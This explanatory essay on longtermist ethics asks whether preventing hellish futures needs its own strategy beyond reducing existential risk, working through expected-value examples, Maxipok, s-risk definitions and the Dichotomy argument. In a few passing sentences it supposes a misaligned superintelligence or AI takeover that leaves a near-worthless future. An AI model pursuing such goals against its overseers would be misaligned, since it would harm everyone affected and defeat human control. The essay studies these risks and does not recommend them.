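# Whether preventing the worst futures needs a separate strategy from achieving good ones

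## The question and the terms it needs

Longtermists disagree about whether preventing the worst possible futures needs its own strategy. Longtermism is the view that the effects of present actions on the very distant future are among the most important facts about those actions. Its proponents largely agree that preventing human extinction matters a great deal, but some futures could be worse than extinction because civilisation survives and contains enormous suffering. Some longtermists think that anyone who tries to make the future go as well as possible on average, or who works to reduce existential risk, has already taken such futures into account. Others think that the worst futures differ from the rest in scale, causes or moral weight, and call for measures that nobody would choose for the sake of good futures alone.

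### Three futures on one scale

The disagreement is easier to see with only three possible futures. In the first, a flourishing civilisation spreads across many galaxies and lasts for billions of years. In the second, humanity dies out this century and nothing takes its place. In the third, a civilisation grows as large and lasts as long as the first, but the lives in it are miserable. Suppose a philanthropist can shift at most one percentage point of probability among these futures. Should she take it from extinction or from misery, and which future should she add it to?

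Longtermists call the stakes astronomical because a spreading civilisation could use so much matter and energy. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, puts the number of accessible star systems at roughly 10²², a one followed by 22 zeros. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed that about ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, which gives 10²³ people in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Ten billion people around each of the 10²² accessible systems would make 10³² people alive at once, compared with some eight billion today. If minds can run on computers, Bostrom's estimate for the supercluster rises to about 10³⁸ human lives for each century that a civilisation uses it. All of these figures are rough, and Bostrom remarked that it matters only that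 they are huge.

He also assumed that these lives would be worth living. He thought this assumed little, since a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably give its members at least minimally decent conditions. But the same stars could sustain the same number of wretched lives, in which case the calculation would measure how many people would suffer.

The usual tool for comparing the philanthropist's options is expected value: the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Put flourishing at 1, extinction at 0 and misery, purely for illustration, at −1. Let the probabilities be 50% for flourishing, 40% for extinction and 10% for misery. The expected value of the future is then

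0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.4.

Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to flourishing adds 0.01 to the expected value, and so does moving one from misery to extinction. If misery is instead valued at −10 and the probabilities stay the same, the expected value falls to −0.5, and moving a point from misery to extinction adds 0.10, ten times as much as moving one from extinction to flourishing. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how far below zero the miserable future lies. Much of the rest depends on whether the philanthropist can reduce the 10% chance of misery as easily as the 40% chance of extinction.

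Extinction is a convenient zero point because an empty future contains nothing good or bad. Futures with positive value are better than extinction, and those with negative value are worse. The choice of zero is a convention, since adding the same amount to every future's value doesn't change how actions rank. But whether misery lies one unit or ten units below extinction is a substantive question, partly about the world and partly about ethics, that no choice of scale can settle. Setting extinction at zero also ignores the deaths of everyone alive when it happens, a loss that is immense by ordinary standards but small compared with the value at stake across 10²² star systems.

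### Existential catastrophe, s-risk and hyperexistential risk

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. An existential risk is a risk of such an event. Existential risk differs from extinction risk, though writers often use the term as if it meant extinction alone. Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually in any case, if only because the universe will run down, and that extinction after our descendants had lasted as long as physics allows would hardly be a catastrophe in the relevant sense. A catastrophe also doesn't require humans to disappear. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a stable global totalitarian regime from which the world never escapes. It also imagines a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people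 and with goals they would not endorse, that creates a future of almost no value but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans have conserved giant pandas.

An s-risk ("s" for suffering) is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale, meaning significant relative to the suffering we should expect in the future anyway. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks*, the text of a 2017 talk, compares risks by scope (how many individuals an event affects) and severity (how bad it is for each of them). A fatal car crash is severe but narrow in scope. Lifelong torture has the same narrow scope and is arguably more severe than death. Human extinction affects all future generations and removes everything valuable from the future. S-risks exceed extinction in both scope and severity, since they could affect sentient life throughout the universe and would fill it with things that are bad in themselves.

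The term "hyperexistential risk" comes from writing on AI. *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains problems in AI alignment, uses it for a "fate worse than death". This means an AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips, the field's stock example of a worthless product. Applied beyond AI, the term means the risk of any outcome worse than a quick death for everyone. The EA Forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Its entry *Hellish existential catastrophe* treats "hyperexistential" as a synonym for "hellish" but has a stricter definition, which requires both the destruction of humanity's potential and negative value on an astronomical scale.

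The three terms overlap without coinciding, as a few cases show:

| Future | Existential catastrophe | S-risk | Hyperexistential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies quickly and nothing follows | Yes | No | No |
| 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ suffering ones | No | Yes | No |
| A quarter of the universe full of suffering, three quarters full of happiness | Depends on the moral view | Yes | Depends on the moral view |
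| A wretched remnant lives on Earth for a thousand years, then dies out | Yes | No | Yes, on Arbital's definition |
| A permanent hell across many galaxies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The future with 10³⁵ happy beings has one sufferer for every ten billion who are happy. The sufferers vastly outnumber all the people who have ever lived, yet the civilisation has realised nearly all of its potential, and on most views it is a wonderful place. The case with a quarter suffering and three quarters happiness is harder, and the Center on Long-Term Risk uses it to qualify its claim that s-risks are the worst existential risks. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard such a universe as humanity's potential fulfilled, while someone who disagrees will call it a catastrophe, perhaps one worse than extinction. "Existential catastrophe" is thus an evaluative term, since applying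 it requires a view about which futures are worth having, whereas applying "s-risk" mostly requires knowing how much suffering there would be.

### The complaint about the s-risk definition

Some people who take hellish futures seriously dislike the term "s-risk" because of an older definition, under which an s-risk involves suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". An intergalactic civilisation with 10³² inhabitants could be close to utopia and still have 10²¹ headaches a year, if one person in every hundred billion got a headache annually. If only the quantity of suffering matters, the old definition covers this civilisation as well as one of the same size in which everyone is tortured all the time, although the first is a paradise by the standards of any society that has ever existed. Even someone who cares only about suffering should all but ignore the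 headaches, as long as the torture world has a non-negligible probability.

The critics also draw a parallel with existential risk. If a risk to humanity's potential were defined as any loss of welfare much larger than all the welfare Earth has seen so far, a delay of a few minutes in settling space that lost civilisation one star system out of 10²⁰ would qualify, though nobody would rank it beside extinction. The word "drastically" excludes such proportionally small losses from the definition of existential risk, but the older definition of s-risk has no equivalent.

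The reply is that "existential risk" is just as broad in another way. It covers both an empty universe and a permanent dystopia, even though the two differ enormously in moral value on suffering-focused views and many others. They are comparable only if one measures both by the good they prevent.

The newer wording, which compares an s-risk with expected future suffering, answers much of the complaint, because the headache world no longer counts for anyone who sees a real chance of something far worse. But the threshold now depends on how much suffering a person expects, so it is higher for a pessimist than for an optimist. The 10²⁵ sufferers in the table count as an s-risk only for a person who does not already expect vastly more suffering than that. "Hyperexistential risk" avoids this problem because it compares the future as a whole with extinction. But it excludes a mostly happy universe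 that contains many sufferers, so it is no use to a person who thinks those sufferers deserve attention in their own right.

### How the dispute arose

The field began with Bostrom's 2003 paper. He argued that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should care less about how soon humanity settles space than about whether it ever does, and he summed this up in the maxim "Minimize existential risk!". In 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he recommended Maxipok, the rule of thumb that one should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. That year the philosopher Nick Beckstead also published a proposed adjustment to the 2003 argument, and Bostrom replied.

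Also in 2013, Brian Tomasik wrote about risks of astronomical future suffering (s-risks), and by the middle of the decade there was a small literature on them. Much of it came from the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. In a 2017 talk, a speaker from the institute said that, as far as he knew, no other organisation in effective altruism focused explicitly on reducing s-risks. He objected to presenting the future as a choice between extinction and utopia, because the possibilities form a continuum from hellish to very good. For some years the two literatures developed mostly separately.

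The argument revived in 2025, when the philosopher William MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) described the prevailing approach as avoiding futures of roughly zero value and proposed trying to make good futures better instead. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to his series expressed the proposal as a formula, in which the expected value of the future is approximately Surviving times Flourishing. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. The formula is convenient, but it assigns roughly zero value to every future that fails the survival test, which fits extinction but not a permanent hell, which would need its own negative term.

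In January 2026 *Beyond Existential Risk* argued directly against Maxipok, claiming that lasting changes to values, institutions and the distribution of power can do as much good in expectation as reducing existential risk. Most of this newer work concerns the gap between a decent future and a superb one. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses hellish futures mainly as a problem for theories that put an upper limit on value. They were more prominent in the *Discussion Thread* of the EA Forum's Existential Choices Debate Week, whose participants weighed the survival of civilisation against the quality of its future. One participant thought the future would have positive value if civilisation survives, "but not robustly so", and found the case for improving the future more robust, provided that anyone can improve it. Another thought that most people already have a strong drive to perpetuate humanity,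 and that effective altruists should therefore concentrate on preventing a future full of suffering. People also still confuse existential catastrophe with extinction, and in May Akova (2026) explained in *Not all extinctions are equal* that existential catastrophe covers more than extinction.

### The two answers

The Center on Long-Term Risk rejects the argument that preventing s-risks must be the best thing to do because they are, by definition, the worst risks. How much good a person can do about a risk also depends on how probable it is, how far anyone can reduce it and how many others are already working on it. People on both sides can accept this and still disagree about whether preventing the worst futures needs a separate strategy.

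People who see no need for a separate strategy argue that expected value already accounts for bad futures. A galaxy full of misery is weighted by its probability and its negative value, so someone who maximises expected value will work on preventing it whenever effort does the most good there. Many would add that reducing existential risk is a useful shortcut, because permanent hells are themselves existential catastrophes and some of the same work, such as AI safety, makes both extinction and hell less likely. On this view, a special rule for the worst outcomes would either be redundant or give those outcomes more weight than their size and probability warrant.

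People who want a separate strategy doubt that preventing extinction does enough to prevent the worst futures. It makes it more likely that there will be a future, but may have little effect on what kind. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of disaster shelters, which may help humanity survive but, to a first approximation, don't change the course of the future after that. The worst futures may also have causes that work on extinction doesn't address, such as conflict between powerful agents who harm others for strategic advantage, and few people study how to prevent them. Some of those who want a separate strategy also hold downside-focused moral views, which in practice recommend mainly making bad things less likely. A person with such a view may put preventing the worst futures first even if she expects the future to contain far more happiness than suffering.

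## What a separate strategy would mean

Someone who asks for a separate strategy may want a separate standard of value, a separate working goal or separate actions. They can consistently want one of these and reject the others.

A separate standard of value would treat the worst futures differently from the rest even if everyone agreed how probable each future is and how much better or worse it is than extinction. A philanthropist would have such a standard if she refused any option that made a permanent hell even slightly more likely, whatever good it also did. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew examines another, a risk-sensitive rule under which a person may reasonably prefer a sure gain to a gamble with higher expected utility. Caring a great deal about suffering doesn't by itself require a separate standard, because the philanthropist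 can give miserable futures a more negative value and still maximise expected value.

People use a working goal to make day-to-day decisions. Nobody can calculate how a grant changes the expected value of the entire future, so organisations aim at something more tractable. Maxipok is one such goal, and "make permanent hells less likely" would be another. Two people who both want to maximise expected value can still disagree about whether one working goal is enough.

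An action is separate if nobody would choose it for any other goal. If preventing extinction and preventing the worst futures called for the same projects, having two goals would make little practical difference.

### Expected value includes the worst futures

Expected value includes the worst futures, though critics sometimes complain that it leaves them out. The sum that Wilkinson defines in *The unexpected value of the future* covers total moral value, so it counts a miserable future like any other. People who apply the standard can still leave such a future out, for instance by giving every failed future a value of zero, but then they have miscalculated expected value.

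Some people reject expected value as the standard. For those who accept it, the open questions are whether working goals such as Maxipok track expected value closely enough, and whether someone guided by those goals would overlook some of the best available actions.

### Three actions compared

Suppose the philanthropist now faces a 20% chance of extinction, a 72% chance of a good future and an 8% chance of a bad one. Extinction has value 0, the good future has value 1 and the bad future has value −k, where k is the badness ratio, the bad future's distance below zero divided by the good future's distance above it. The expected value of the future is 0.72 − 0.08k. She can afford one of three projects that cost the same.

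- Action A cuts the probability of extinction by 0.01, or one percentage point. Nine tenths of that probability goes to the good future and one tenth to the bad one, so A is worth 0.009 − 0.001k.
- Action B moves 0.001 of probability from the bad future to extinction. It might be a safeguard that leaves an empty world where there would have been a hell. It is worth 0.001k.
- Action C moves 0.001 from the bad future to the good one, perhaps by preventing a conflict that would have ended in misery. It is worth 0.001(1 + k).

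A shifts ten times as much probability as B or C, but the choice still depends on k. The table gives the value of each action in thousandths:

| k | A | B | C | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 2 | A |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | A and C tie |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | C |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 7 | C |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 10 | C |
| 12 | −3 | 12 | 13 | C |

C is always worth 0.001 more than B, because a good future is better than an empty one. A is worth less than C once k exceeds 4, and less than B once k exceeds 4.5. When k exceeds 9, A does more harm than good, because the small chance of a bad surviving civilisation outweighs the much larger chance of a good one.

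If k is between 4 and 9, reducing extinction risk is still worthwhile, but it is no longer the best use of the money. *Ethics of existential risk*, an EA Forum entry, likewise distinguishes moral views that regard existential risk reduction as good on balance from views that would make it a priority. An argument that survival is better than extinction shows only that k is below 9, whereas the case for funding A ahead of C requires showing that k is below 4.

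MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, estimates that a person who is uncertain between moral views should give bads such as suffering roughly four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness. If the bad future contained as much suffering as the good one contained happiness, k would then be roughly 4 to 10, a range that includes all three thresholds. MacAskill suspects, though he is far from certain, that securing more of the good is generally a higher priority than work on s-risks. He expects people to create bads less often than they pass up chances to create goods, and he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce. In the example, those reasons would mean a smaller chance of the bad future and smaller shifts for B and C.

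### The break-even condition

The threshold of 9 comes from the one-in-ten chance that a surviving civilisation turns out badly. Call this chance the bad share, q. In the example it is 0.08 ÷ 0.80 = 0.1. Each unit of probability that moves from extinction to survival adds (1 − q) × 1 for the good futures and q × (−k) for the bad ones. The total, 1 − q − qk, is positive only if

k < (1 − q)/q.

The limit on k is 99 when q is 0.01, 9 when q is 0.1, and 1 when q is 0.5. At 0.5, survival is worth having only if the bad future is less bad than the good one is good. Under the same condition, the limit on the bad share q for a given k is 1/(1 + k).

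*Beyond Existential Risk* describes an extreme case in which a pleasant civilisation confined to one solar system already comes close to the best possible value, while badness keeps growing with the resources that go into it. In that case, k is more than 10²². A bad share of about one in 10²² would be enough to make survival bad in expectation, and few people would claim to know that the probability of hell is lower than that.

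### What a count of catastrophes leaves out

Suppose the philanthropist follows Maxipok and considers only the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, which includes both extinction and a permanent hell. That probability starts at 0.720. A raises it to 0.729, C raises it to 0.721 and B leaves it unchanged. She therefore ranks the actions A, C, B and gives B no value. Because k doesn't enter the calculation, her assessment is the same whether hell is as bad as the good future is good or a million times worse.

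The blind spot arises because the category is so broad. Greaves works with definitions that count as an existential catastrophe any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. In one version, an event qualifies if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value that immediate, painless extinction would destroy, and she suggests 90% or 50% as a reasonable cut-off. This sets a minimum for how bad an event must be, but no maximum. With k at 4, the future in the example has an expected value of 0.40, so extinction would lose 0.40, while the arrival of the bad future would lose 4.40, eleven times as much. With k above 9, extinction would be an improvement, so it no longer works as a benchmark. Greaves acknowledges that these definitions pick out very bad events only if extinction is very bad.

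If only permanent losses count as existential catastrophes, the definition can also exclude outcomes that are just as bad. Greaves imagines a sadist who, within this century, creates more people than would be expected to live after 2200 and tortures them all. The victims leave no descendants, the sadist dies and the world returns to normal. Measured by expected value, this could be as bad as extinction, but it wouldn't count because the loss isn't permanent. Greaves considers the case unrealistic and thinks it may be sensible to exclude it, to keep attention on more likely dangers. That is a fair reason for choosing a working goal, even though the goal won't always match the expected-value standard it serves.

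A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post that summarises *Beyond Existential Risk*, defends Maxipok by arguing that a rule of thumb should not have to give good answers in every invented case. The commenter writes that Maxipok is a heuristic, so it is neither true nor false and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics people might have adopted. Before discarding it, the commenter would want practical guidance for finding better actions as well as proof that they exist.

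By that test, Maxipok does well in the example when k is below 4, because A is then the best action. The obvious alternative, minimizing the probability of the bad future, does no better overall. B and C both lower that probability from 0.080 to 0.079, and A raises it to 0.081, so the philanthropist would rank B and C equally and put A last, again at every value of k. That would be a serious mistake if k were 1, when A does four times as much good as C and eight times as much as B. If she adopts both goals, she still needs some estimate of k to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

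### Splitting an action's impact

*Beyond Existential Risk* has a formula that separates avoiding catastrophe from improving the futures that avoid it. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. The letter x marks these quantities when someone takes the action, and b marks them under a baseline in which she wastes the time or money instead. The action's impact is then

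(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The first part, the existential impact, comes from changing how likely a catastrophe is, and the second, the trajectory impact, comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

The paper illustrates why the split matters with a case it calls Strong World Government. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons could kill everyone, and governments can reduce this risk from 1% to zero by forming a powerful world government. But that government would permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5%. If a future with neither the catastrophe nor the world government has value 1, the existential impact of forming the government is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. Forming it therefore lowers the expected value of the future by 0.04, although anyone who looks only at existential risk would support it.

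The formula measures value relative to a guarantee of catastrophe, so catastrophe is its zero point. This works when all catastrophes are about equally bad. In the philanthropist's case they aren't. Let L be the average value of the future given that a catastrophe happens, so that the expected value of the future is PK + (1 − P)L. Subtracting the baseline from the result of the action and rearranging gives

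(Px − Pb)(Kb − Lb) + Px(Kx − Kb) + (1 − Px)(Lx − Lb).

The last term is the gain from making catastrophes less bad on average. It vanishes if every catastrophe has the same value, and if that value is zero the formula reduces to the original one. In the example the average catastrophe starts at −0.08k ÷ 0.28, or about −0.29k. The three actions then divide as follows, with rounded figures:

| Action | Fewer catastrophes | Better futures without catastrophe | Less bad catastrophes | Total |
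|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.009 + 0.0026k | 0 | −0.0036k | 0.009 − 0.001k |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.001k | 0.001k |
| C | 0.001 + 0.0003k | 0 | 0.0007k | 0.001 + 0.001k |

All of B's value comes from the last term, and so does most of the part of C's value that grows with k. A's last term is negative because A removes only extinctions, the mildest catastrophes on the list, and adds a few hells, which makes the average remaining catastrophe worse.

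The calculation changes if hells don't count as catastrophes. In a supplement to his series, MacAskill and Philip Trammell say that humanity fails to survive only if something essentially guarantees a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, where 100% is the value of a best feasible future. A permanent hell is far from zero, so it counts as survival, and they say that s-risks belong under Flourishing. Their formula, Surviving times Flourishing, can therefore account for hell by lowering Flourishing, possibly below zero, without adding a separate negative term.

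In the example, Surviving starts at 0.80 and Flourishing at 0.9 − 0.1k. A raises Surviving to 0.81, C leaves it unchanged and B lowers it to 0.799. Anyone who maximised Surviving alone would again rank the actions A, C, B, and would now think B harmful. MacAskill and Trammell avoid this mistake by counting both factors, but they also assume that Flourishing is positive, which makes raising Surviving good. In the example, this means assuming that k is below 9.

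### What the example assumes

The thresholds of 4 and 4.5 depend above all on the sizes of the shifts. A moves ten times as much probability as B or C, and nothing in the theory requires that ratio. Let r be the size of the shift from B or C divided by the size of A's. C then beats A when k is greater than 1/(r + q) − 1, and B beats A when k is greater than (1 − q)/(r + q). With q still at 0.1, the thresholds move a long way:

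| Shift from B or C, when A shifts 0.01 | C beats A when k is above | B beats A when k is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 0.004 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0 (C always wins) | 0.8 |

The 0.004 row represents a 5% cut in the 8% chance of a bad future, the same proportion by which A cuts the extinction risk. If equal budgets bought equal proportional reductions, C would be the better choice whenever the bad future was worse than the good one was good. If the worst futures were a hundred times harder to influence than extinction, A would be the better choice unless it was close to doing harm. Two people can therefore agree on k and q and still choose different projects because they disagree about what money can change.

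The example also assumes that the worlds A saves are typical of surviving worlds, which MacAskill and Trammell give a reason to doubt. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and Flourishing at 1%. Flourishing averages 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that she is in the badly run world, and the expected Flourishing of the future she saved is only 1.9%. They add that dangerous worlds may also contain more threats and more risk of astronomical suffering, in which case preventing a catastrophe could be bad even if the future as a whole is better than extinction. In the philanthropist's example, q should therefore be the share of bad worlds among those A saves. If those worlds split 8 good to 2 bad instead of 9 to 1, A is worth 0.008 − 0.002k and does harm when k is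 above 4.

MacAskill and Trammell also give an opposing argument. If computing power yields more capability than people expect, AI takeover is more likely, but each unit of computation could also produce more value, so the worlds where someone prevents takeover might be unusually good. They find this argument weaker but call the matter debatable.

Setting the value of extinction at exactly zero is also a simplification, because another civilisation might settle space in our place. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that another species on Earth would develop a civilisation if *Homo sapiens* alone died out. They think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos if no intelligent life from Earth did. If a replacement civilisation were certain to appear and did as well on average as our descendants would have, A would achieve nothing, while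 C would be worth as much as before.

Finally, the example treats k as a known number. Someone who is unsure of k and maximises expected value should use its average, if k is independent of the probabilities. That average can be far from her best guess. Suppose she is 99% confident that k is 1 and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 1,000. The average is about 11, so A does harm in expectation, even though she is nearly certain that k is low enough for A to be the best of the three.

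## The argument that reducing existential risk covers both

The best-known case for concentrating on existential risk is Bostrom's. He made it in *Astronomical Waste* and extended it ten years later in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If it succeeds, the philanthropist can leave permanent hells to the same programme of work that deals with extinction. It rests on five premises:

1. A civilisation that survives could sustain an astronomical number of lives, and those lives would be worth living.
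2. The value of the future grows with the number of such lives, and a life counts for as much in a billion years as it does now.
3. An existential catastrophe would destroy all or nearly all of that value, whereas a delay in settling space would lose only a sliver of it.
4. People alive today can change the probability of existential catastrophe by more than a vanishing amount.
5. Nothing else they can do changes the expected value of the future by as much.

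It follows that anyone who wants to do as much good as possible, impartially, should work on reducing existential risk.

### Safety against speed

Bostrom estimated in 2003 that every second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential human lives, even if all of them are biological. He concluded that utilitarians should still put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, as "priority number one, two, three and four", because galaxies last for billions of years and nobody can realistically change the date of settlement by more than years or decades. If the stars stay usable for one billion years, a year's delay wastes a billionth of the total, while cutting existential risk by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it, as much as ten million years of delay would waste.

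This comparison doesn't depend on how good the future will be, as long as it is good on balance. Delay loses a fraction of the future's value and safety saves a fraction of that same value, so the value cancels out. But the 2003 paper compares safety only with speed, not with making surviving civilisations better or making hells less likely. The huge numbers are no help in choosing between those options, because they multiply the value of all of them. For example, a reform that permanently made life 1% better across the supercluster would benefit the same astronomical population.

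Bostrom relaxed the second premise in several ways. His conclusion still holds if the future is discounted somewhat, or if only part of what matters adds up across people. It is less secure on "person-affecting" views, which give weight to people who exist or will exist anyway and none to creating extra happy people. On such a view, he estimated, sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. The stakes become astronomical again only if some people alive today might live to enjoy the settled galaxies, and in that case speed matters as well as safety.

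In the 2013 paper, Bostrom shows that the argument doesn't depend on space settlement. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, saves 10⁸ lives in expectation. He also proposes maxipok as a working goal based on this argument.

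### How the category takes in hells

Bostrom has always used "existential risk" to cover more than extinction. His earlier paper *Existential Risks* reserves the term for risks that are both global and terminal, and its examples of terminal harm include permanent enslavement. A worldwide Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be horrible but endurable, because people could recover.

In 2013 Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four classes. The first is extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. In the third, flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. In the fourth, subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but then permanently ruins them. A galaxy-wide hell would normally be a flawed realisation, or a subsequent ruination if a better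 period came first. Someone who follows Maxipok therefore has a reason to prevent it, but has exactly as much reason to prevent an empty universe.

### Dichotomy

The fifth premise, that nothing else does as much good, is the hardest to defend. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes a reply to Beckstead in which Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the plausible futures divide fairly cleanly into very good and very bad ones. The concept is less useful if many scenarios are about equally plausible and their value varies continuously.

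*Beyond Existential Risk* turns this remark into a precise claim called Dichotomy, which concerns the difference that intelligent life of human origin makes to the value of the universe. According to Dichotomy, most of the probability lies in two clusters, one at low or near-zero value and the other at some high positive value, and no action can move the future outside them. The second condition matters because people might be able to steer towards a value between the clusters even if such a value is currently unlikely.

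The paper also states Maxipok as a testable claim that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must be close to near-best in its effect on existential risk. For instance, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible impact overall might achieve 88% of the greatest possible impact through existential risk alone.

This form of Maxipok follows from Dichotomy and two further assumptions. The first is that people can meaningfully change the total probability of the catastrophe cluster. The second is that improving the future within either cluster gains very little compared with moving it from the catastrophe cluster to the high-value one. If all three hold, nearly all the value of the best actions must come from reducing the probability of catastrophe.

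Differences in value within a cluster count as "very little" only if they are small relative to the changes in probability that people can achieve. Suppose values in the good cluster run from 0.95 to 1. An action certain to lift a surviving civilisation from the bottom of the cluster to the top would add about 0.05, as much as removing five percentage points of extinction risk. Few projects could reliably achieve either, but clusters that look narrow on a graph can still be too wide to justify Maxipok.

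### Whether surviving societies converge

Bostrom gave one reason to expect two clusters. He wrote that extinction is all or nothing, and that many sufficiently good civilisations might over time approach the best possible course. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of possible value would go on to achieve 90%. This could happen because people work out what is right and act on it, or because cultural evolution pushes every society towards the same destination.

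The paper's main counterexample is an immortal dictator with complete control over a stable world. Society would depend mostly on what the dictator wanted, and he would have no competitors to force a change. He might learn what is morally best and not care. If learning it would make him care, he could avoid the relevant arguments to protect his existing preferences. His society could be anything from the worst possible to the best possible.

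An economic argument supports the other side. Most people want more for themselves up to a point and care at least slightly about doing good. Suppose a person's utility is ln(x) + y/1,000,000, where x is spending on herself and y is spending on moral causes. An extra unit spent on herself adds about 1/x to her utility, while a unit given away adds 1/1,000,000, so once x reaches a million, she gains more by giving away each further unit. With a budget of a trillion, she would give away 99.9999% of it, even though her moral motive is very weak. If future people are immensely rich, most of the cosmos might go to moral causes by the same logic.

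The weakness is that the calculation favours any preference that doesn't fade with wealth, whether or not it is good. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions people who might want to collect star systems like stamps, or build endless temples to a god. Competition for status can also absorb unlimited resources, because everybody can want to be the richest. A slight but unfading desire to punish enemies would absorb resources just as reliably.

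Another defence of convergence supposes that future people want to do whatever is right, rather than promote something they already value. If they pooled their evidence and arguments, their moral beliefs might converge, which gives some reason to expect similar outcomes among them. But they could agree on something false, and the argument doesn't apply to people who simply want different things, such as one who wants to help chickens and another who wants to help cows. Bostrom's remark is also limited to civilisations that are already sufficiently good. Even if all of those converged on the optimum, the probability of starting out in a miserable civilisation would not change.

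### Whether only the best uses of resources matter

Dichotomy could be true without convergence if the best use of matter and energy were vastly better than everything else. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the hypothetical good that yields the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If classical hedonism is right, valorium might be whatever computation produces the most pleasure per joule. The future of a civilisation that made valorium would be so good that a future without it would have almost no value by comparison.

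The paper's exact version of the claim divides the likely uses of resources that have positive value into those within 10% of the efficiency of the very best use and the rest. The claim is that the rest are, on average, less than a thousandth as efficient as the near-best uses. It is limited to likely uses because what matters is what future people will try to make. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but people can still deliberately make valuable ones, just as General Motors produces cars even though almost no possible arrangement is a working car. The paper is agnostic about whether the claim is true, partly because the evidence on how far human experiences vary in intensity is mixed.

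The test leaves out every use of resources with negative value, so it could come out true even if the worst uses were as extreme in the other direction. *Beyond Existential Risk* itself assigns some extra probability to both ends of the range, because some future actors will try to maximise the good and far fewer, but not zero, will try to maximise the bad.

Even if nothing but valorium is worth much, different groups may divide the resources among themselves. Suppose one group makes valorium on 30% of the accessible star systems and everyone else produces a thousandth as much value per system. The future is then worth about 0.3, well away from both clusters, and changing that group's share at the time of settlement would change the future's value in proportion. Now suppose another group, holding 5% of the systems, fills them with misery k times as bad per system as valorium is good. The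 total is roughly 0.3 − 0.05k, which is negative when k is more than about 6. A future can therefore be worse than extinction even if the group creating misery holds only a sixth as many systems as the group making valorium.

One objection is that if territory were divided among a vast number of groups, good and bad territories would average out. Possible futures would then differ little in total value, and the main task would be to survive until the division. This has some force if the groups' values are independent. But many groups might inherit the same values from whoever wrote the rules of settlement, and the average would then depend on what those values were.

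*Beyond Existential Risk* adds that people should be uncertain about all of this, and that mixing a two-cluster distribution with a smooth one leaves plenty of probability in the middle. A supporter of Dichotomy can answer that more is at stake if Dichotomy is true, so it should dominate the average even at low probability. But by the same reasoning, a still more extreme view would then dominate, and this sequence has no natural end. If a view on which the best uses are a thousand times better than the rest outweighs one on which they are ten times better, then one on which they are 100,000 times better outweighs both, unless it is at least a hundred times less likely than the thousandfold view. According to the paper, there is no rational basis for being that confident against the more extreme view.

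### If only extinction leaves a lasting mark

Maxipok might be right for a different reason. Perhaps the effects of dictatorships, wars and moral revolutions all fade over millions of years, so that only catastrophes have permanent effects. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that this would support a narrower rule, maximising the chance that civilisation of human origin survives. An AI takeover might not count as a failure under that rule, because the AI's civilisation would be of human origin.

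If the effects of everything short of extinction faded, permanently terrible futures would be impossible, and most of the case for a separate strategy would disappear. But according to the paper, it is at least as likely as extinction that some values or institutions will become effectively permanent this century. Two mechanisms could preserve a cruel regime as well as a kind one. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by storing copies of itself and checking them against the original. Groups that settle distant star systems might also hold them permanently, if defending a system is much easier than attacking it.

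### Strong World Government with a bad tail

In the Strong World Government case, following Maxipok means supporting a government that removes a 1% extinction risk but permanently lowers the future's value by 5%, even though expected value falls by 0.04. Removing an extinction risk in exchange for a lasting loss of value is worthwhile only if the risk is larger than the loss, so here the risk would have to exceed 5%.

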